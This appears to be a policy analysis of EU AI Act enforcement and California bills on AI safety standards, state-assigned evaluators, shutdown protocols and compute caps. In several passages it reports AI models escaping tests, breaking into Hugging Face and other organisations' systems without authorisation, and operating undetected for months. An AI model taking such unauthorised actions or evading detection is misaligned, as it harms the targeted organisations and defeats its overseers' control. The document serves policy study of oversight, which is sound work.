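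The Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these instructions requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined.

Its power to demand better safeguards is narrower. It can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The Office therefore can't send back a framework just for being weak, the way American bank regulators can with a resolution plan. It can threaten a fine for breaching Article 55 or do the technical work of showing that the model is dangerous.

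A company under pressure may offer to take specific measures, and the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision. The company could not then drop the promise by revising its framework. A state's air plan similarly becomes enforceable once the EPA approves it, but the Commission's process starts with a dispute about a particular risk.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the rate of its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion over a full year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. The actual limit will be much lower because it is based on the previous year's turnover and the company is growing fast.

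The Commission can fine a company if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, withheld or misstated information, refused access to a model, or ignored a requested measure. Breaking a promise in a safety framework is not itself grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that doing so also infringed the Act. The Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets the amount, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

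### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission could not use these powers during the first year the duties applied. It instead held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and said these would remain its first choice after 2 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed parts of the Act but not enforcement against the largest models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the rules for AI in high-risk uses will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 marks no changes to the articles on evaluations, requested measures or fines.

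The powers took effect shortly after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

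On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the Office, described its earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

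On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The requests went to OpenAI over Hugging Face and to Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were new or part of the August batch.

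*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. Both sides can find some support in the text. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before release, and OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use.

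The narrower reading would leave a serious gap, because a company could keep its most dangerous model in-house and have no obligations to the Office for it. Signatories of the Code have promised to manage risks before release too, but the Code is voluntary and can't give the Commission powers beyond those in the Act.

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer or restricted or recalled a model. This is unsurprising after only four months, since the Commission must let a company respond before fining it. The Office's rejection of the volunteered documents is still a better sign than anything in the record of the vocational plans, where federal officials rarely asked for more than the required assurances.

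### Is the burden too great?

Meta was right that the Code contains more than the Act. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its models but doesn't mention independent evaluators, six-monthly updates or random samples. The Commission answers that companies can comply in other ways, which is only partly convincing, because it expects a company that hasn't signed to compare its measures with the Code's and warns that such a company may face more questions.

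For the largest developers, the extra work is probably small compared with the cost of training a model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote frameworks and tested for dangerous abilities before the Code existed. The burden could be much heavier for companies well behind them. The Code's drafters assumed the duties would apply to only five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or let companies quickly challenge the presumption that a model is risky. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their model reports.

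### Too few people to read the filings

The same drafters wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before enforcement began. With five to 15 companies to watch, the unit had about two to seven people for each. The Federal Reserve had about 13 people for each of the 11 banks whose plans it reviewed in 2015.

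The drafters praised the Office's staff but said that constant deadlines left nobody with the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They thought Britain's AI Security Institute recruited better because it paid technical staff far more than usual for government, hired quickly and approached candidates directly. Without technical staff who follow the frontier, the Office may have to take a company's word for whether its tests were good enough. Outside experts can help with a particular evaluation, but they can't replace staff who know what the company promised six months earlier.

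### Confidential filing and publication

The Code requires a company to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Critics can therefore rarely tell whether a full filing was good, or whether the Office noticed its faults. In August, Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv which companies had received the requests.

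California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework was public. But transcripts of successful cyberattacks and lists of a safeguard's weak points are poorly suited to publication, and a company can show them to the Office in confidence. The Office would also have learned more than "less than a factor of 2" if Anthropic had sent it the unredacted research figures.

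The two methods can support each other because the biggest developers operate in both places. A watchdog group that spots a suspicious sentence in a framework published for California could report it through the Office's complaint channel, and the Office could compare it with the confidential test results.

### Demanding changes and suing afterwards

Unlike California's attorney general, the AI Office can act before a company breaks a commitment. If it evaluates a model and finds a serious risk that the company's framework overlooked, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market.

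The difference matters most for a developer that promises very little and so can easily keep its promises. In Europe, that developer would still have to persuade the AI Office that its model was safe enough, provided the Office had the staff to test the claim.

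## Proposals for state-set standards and outside verification of AI developers

California's frontier AI law lets each large developer write its own safety rules, and no official has to check that the rules are good or that the company follows them. On 18 September 2026, after AI models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend changes. The agency reported in November, and on 7 December legislators introduced bills that would carry out much of its advice. Two draft federal laws could override some of this work.

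Newsom's order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asked whether four additions to the law would be feasible and effective:

- independent verifiers, outside bodies that check a developer's safety claims or its compliance, working inside the labs of every large developer
- verification of each developer's safety framework, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would keep testing
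- a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report, to cover loss of control

### What California's November report recommends

The Government Operations Agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written with advice from four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its main recommendation is that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

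This goes further than Newsom's order, in which he asked about checking documents against standards that a verifier considered adequate. If verifiers choose the standard, a developer can look for a verifier whose standard is easy to meet.

A state standard would also change what an outside auditor can find. Suppose a hypothetical company's framework promises three days of outside testing before each release. An auditor who checks the company against its own framework can check only whether the testing lasted three days. If the state required three weeks, the same auditor would have to report that the framework fell short. The company would also gain less from vague wording, because it would have to meet the state's minimum whatever its framework promised, though it could still be vague about everything above that minimum.

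The agency also wants developers to write protocols for containing and shutting down a dangerous model, and to have outsiders verify them. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. A shutdown protocol is another required plan and could be as hollow as BP's plan for collecting oil. But a verifier can test it much more cheaply than BP's skimmers, by calling a drill and timing how long the company takes to switch off every copy of the model. The drill would have to include copies running on other companies' computers, though no protocol can switch off a model once people have downloaded its weights.

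Officials may hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals, banks and software companies rely on, for the same reason that they seldom cut off Medicaid money. They could halt a training run more easily, because that mostly hurts the developer.

The last recommendation would give the state the power to cap the development and use of recursively self-improving AI systems, which design their own successors without human input. Under its own policy, Anthropic would respond to faster AI research mainly with better security, logging and testing, and would judge for itself whether to slow down.

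Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom invited Congress to adopt the state's framework, or at least treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Auditors and verifiers under the 2026 laws

California had already passed two laws on outside checking in September 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", which review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them.

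An auditor under AB 1405 could conduct conformity and performance reviews, confirming that a developer's framework covers the ten subjects SB 53 lists and that the company ran the tests it promised. A verifier under SB 813 should also ask whether the tests were any good, or whether the company had set its capability thresholds so high that no model would reach them. California has not had this kind of substantive review until now.

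An analysis for the California Assembly of an earlier version of the verifier bill shows how the two roles might fit together. Under that version, a state commission would have written minimum standards based on the law's requirements and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. It could have suspended auditors or removed them from the register, and would have chosen the best qualified as verifiers, "effectively super-auditors". Newsom's order gives the work to the Government Operations Agency instead, so at least part of this arrangement has changed.

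Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire a verifier, which is why Newsom had to ask whether the state should require it. A developer that wants a verifier hires one under contract. The verifier's finding leads to a recommendation, which the developer can ignore.

The finding could still have legal effects. If a verifier tells a company that a safeguard doesn't work, the company would take a risk by telling the public that it does, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Someone harmed by the model could also cite the finding in a negligence suit. But as long as hiring a verifier is voluntary, these effects give developers with weak safeguards, who most need checking, a good reason not to hire one.

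The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verifier, and until 1 December 2027 to implement the auditors' law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 and to show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

### The Carnegie case for building on disclosure

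The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published eight days before the state's report, keeps company-written frameworks at the centre. Ziosi and her co-authors argue that because AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state should trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies would then verify what the companies said. This follows Coglianese and Lazer's case for required planning and shares its weakness, since a firm can omit information that only it has.

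The Carnegie writers say SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to build up the supply of outside evaluators and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They disagree with the state's report mostly about timing. The report recommends baseline standards now, whereas they worry that rules written too early will entrench ineffective policies.

They advise California to settle early how detailed frameworks should be, because they expect that choice to shape how the state manages risk for years. More detail makes a breach easier to spot, but under SB 53 it also makes the company easier to fine, and a detailed description of a test may be out of date within months.

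California could reduce this conflict by asking for different kinds of detail in different documents. Developers could state in the framework what test result would make them delay a release, who decides, and who outside the company will check the result. These terms can last for years. The report on each model could describe the particular tests, which change with every release. A developer that wrote only "we test thoroughly" in its framework would fail this requirement, but developers could still replace obsolete tests with better ones.

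The case for learning from disclosure depends on companies being required to disclose what went wrong. It is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's model, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the state, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary accounts. The office is promoting a bill, but SB 53's narrow definition of an incident supports its complaint.

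### AB 1 and evaluators chosen by the state

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. It would amend SB 53 and keep its published frameworks, but add requirements, outside evaluators and emergency powers. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that it would also cover more companies and reach the development of models. These are the main differences:

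| | SB 53, now in force | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | More than 10²⁵ |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Who writes the standard | The developer | The developer, within requirements that the state adds |
| Who verifies | Nobody regularly | Evaluators whom the state assigns to each large developer |
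| Who can stop a model | No official has a specific power to | The Office of Emergency Services, by emergency order |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |

Measuring size by research spending would cover well-funded start-ups that have few customers. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

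Developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. The requirement for internal use matters because OpenAI's model was still unreleased when it attacked Hugging Face. The developer would still make the first assessment, but the evaluator could then question it while the model was in training, months before an annual auditor would arrive.

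The emergency orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The office could also order a company to disclose information about an incident. The power to suspend a model resembles the EU's power to restrict or recall one, although AB 1 would give it to an agency whose usual work is disaster response. The agency would need to find out quickly whether an alarm was real, and the resident evaluators are the obvious people to ask.

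The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would enforce much of it, is a sponsor. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. He reports that individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it, though this doesn't commit their employers.

### SB 27 and limits on computing power

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit how fast developers can improve their models. Every month, a large developer would have to publish how it divided its computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent verifier would check the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power a company uses for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or limit the use of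 a new model to automate research inside the company.

Under the proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, the state would set a numerical standard and an outsider would verify compliance. The power to delay concerns a company's internal use of a model more than its public release, because a model can accelerate research without any customer seeing it. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a limit. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

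A limit on the share of computing power used for research is easier to check than a promise to reduce risks "sufficiently", but a developer could meet it without slowing down. In another invented example, the state caps research at 30% of a company's computing power. A company with a million chips could use 300,000 of them for research. If it doubled its total to serve more customers, it could use 600,000, and its research might speed up while the percentage stayed the same. The same cap would restrict a smaller rival with few customers much more. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who likes AB 1, has doubts about SB 27 because it uses fractional caps.

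A company could also relabel its work. Research on making a model follow instructions may both reduce risk and produce a more capable product, so the verifier would have to know what each large computing job was for. Minimum shares may still help, since the minimums Congress set in the vocational grants for disadvantaged and disabled students probably redirected some money to them.

Mowshowitz supports SB 27 too, but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both bills, also thinks it could begin in 2027, though he calls this very uncertain. If they are wrong, the state would be delaying useful research to prevent a distant danger. The requirement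 to consider milder options gives developers a way to make that argument.

Other legislators want to go further. A package of Senate bills introduced that day would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The legislature begins serious work on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. All these texts may change then, as SB 53 did when it lost its audit requirement and most of its maximum fine at the same stage.

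### Two federal drafts

Congress could remove much of what California adds. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which has not been formally introduced. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

Under this draft, the federal government would set the standard developers must meet while building a model. If a court read "development" in its ordinary sense, California could no longer use SB 27 to limit research or AB 1 to suspend a training run. Rules on what happens after release might remain valid. Developers published the first safety frameworks only in 2023, so three years is a long time in this field.

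There is a good argument for one national standard. A model trained in Texas can cause harm in California, and developers would otherwise have to satisfy several sets of evaluators who might demand different tests. But overriding state laws leaves a gap if the federal framework is weaker than those laws or if the federal government is slow to enforce it. Under the Clean Air Act, a state's failure to plan triggers a federal plan. States would get a better bargain if their rules were suspended only once a federal agency had standards and evaluators in place.

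Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill. Politico published the confidential text in October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). Evaluators of developers would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic has called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

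The main difference from AB 1 is that the government would need a judge's agreement to stop a release. This would protect developers from an official who acted out of panic or for political reasons. But it is hard to show that this kind of danger is "imminent." Newsom's order notes that AI agents had worked, in some cases undetected for months, to hack other companies. The day before such a campaign began, a government lawyer would have had little evidence to show a judge. To keep the protection but lose less time, legislators could let an agency suspend a model for a few days and require it to justify any longer suspension in court.

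There is also no licence for evaluators, so a developer could hire anyone who claimed to be one. California's registry is supposed to prevent that.

### Who pays the evaluator

Bauer-Kahan has described the conflict of interest facing evaluators who contract with the companies they check. Evaluators told her they were cautious because they wanted the companies "to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

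Some invented figures show how strong the pressure could be. Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects the contract to last five years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points would cost the evaluator about $4 million on average. Only an unusually principled firm, or one facing a heavy penalty for lenient reports, would accept that loss.

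Experimental evidence suggests that changing these incentives helps. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

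AB 1 would make the first of these changes by having the state assign the evaluators. Assignment alone may achieve less than the Gujarat experiment did, because the experiment combined several changes. If the state also collected a fee from developers and paid the evaluators itself, a developer could not punish a critical report by ending a contract. Rechecking will be harder than it was in Gujarat. A second inspector can measure a chimney in an afternoon, but a second team of AI evaluators would need the same access, the same version of the model and perhaps several weeks.

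An evaluator who doesn't depend on the developer for fees may still hope for a job there. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. The state could limit this by making evaluators wait before they work for a company they have checked, but that would make them harder to recruit.

### Too few evaluators

Recruitment is already difficult. If each of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 needed a resident team of eight, which is a guess, California would have to find 96 people who understood biological weapons, cyberattacks or the ways a model can evade control. The EU's unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in August. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, so people with relevant skills exist,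 but many of them already have other work.

AB 1 would increase the demand by covering more companies. The cost of hosting evaluators would be hardest on the smallest of them, since a company that spends $110 million a year on research has far less room for it than one that spends billions. Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the bills therefore favour the biggest labs, and answers that the bills put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs. His answer holds for small companies, which would be exempt, but not for those just above the threshold.

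The state could begin with the few developers with the most capable models and add others as it trains more evaluators. Bank regulators likewise took the plans of the 11 largest filers first. Starting small would also help with the timetable, because California will not finish setting up its auditor system until December 2027 and Illinois's audits begin in January 2028. If Woodside is right about 2027, full verification may come after the event for which it is most needed.

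### Presence, access and checklists

An evaluator inside the lab may not learn more than one outside it. Government inspectors worked inside American meat plants and still could not judge whether the plants' plans were sound. If California gives its evaluators a list of required tests and too little time, they probably won't be able to judge the labs' plans either.

Detailed standards make this more likely, because an evaluator who has checked every item can cite the list to defend a lenient report. But without any list, two evaluators may judge the same model differently, and a developer that fails can reasonably complain that it didn't know the rules. The earlier version of the verifier bill offered a sensible compromise. Auditors would have checked a minimum standard published in advance, and a smaller group of more expert verifiers would have judged whether the system went beyond it.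 The state would need to make that second judgement compulsory for the most dangerous models, or developers would stop at the minimum.

The other limit is access, since METR saw Anthropic's internal data only with the company's permission, and Anthropic could redact what METR found. A state-assigned evaluator could give the state a full report and publish a redacted version to protect the company's legitimate secrets. Legislators should write these terms into the statute, because an evaluator who has to negotiate them with each developer is back in the position Bauer-Kahan described.

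Even complete access to a company's records is of little use if the company doesn't record what its models do. A state standard could therefore start by requiring developers to log their models' actions and keep the logs.

### Whether fixed standards will age

Standards in a statute can become obsolete quickly. SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. In the example in Anthropic's policy, a company triples the efficiency of its methods in an ordinary year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model from September 2025 with 10²⁵ operations about two years and one month later, and the law would not cover the new model. AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which would address the problem for roughly another two years.

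Specific tests become outdated faster than that, because a model can go from failing nearly every task to passing nearly all of them between two releases. A developer required to keep running an old test may also present an easy pass as proof of safety. This is the best argument for letting companies choose their own methods, and the Carnegie paper relies on a version of it.

But the argument applies much less to standards for conduct. A requirement to let an independent team test every model before release, to keep logs, or to report a loss of control within 24 hours will make sense for several generations of models. The state could put those duties in the statute and let an agency update the tests and numerical limits. SB 27's quarterly caps would work this way. Frequent revision also makes planning harder, because a training run can last longer than a quarter and the limit may change before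 the run finishes.

Quarterly revision would also have been too slow in August 2026, when OpenAI warned about Astra after a few days of tests. With so little time, the state would have to rely on an evaluator who was already on site and an official willing to act on a phone call.
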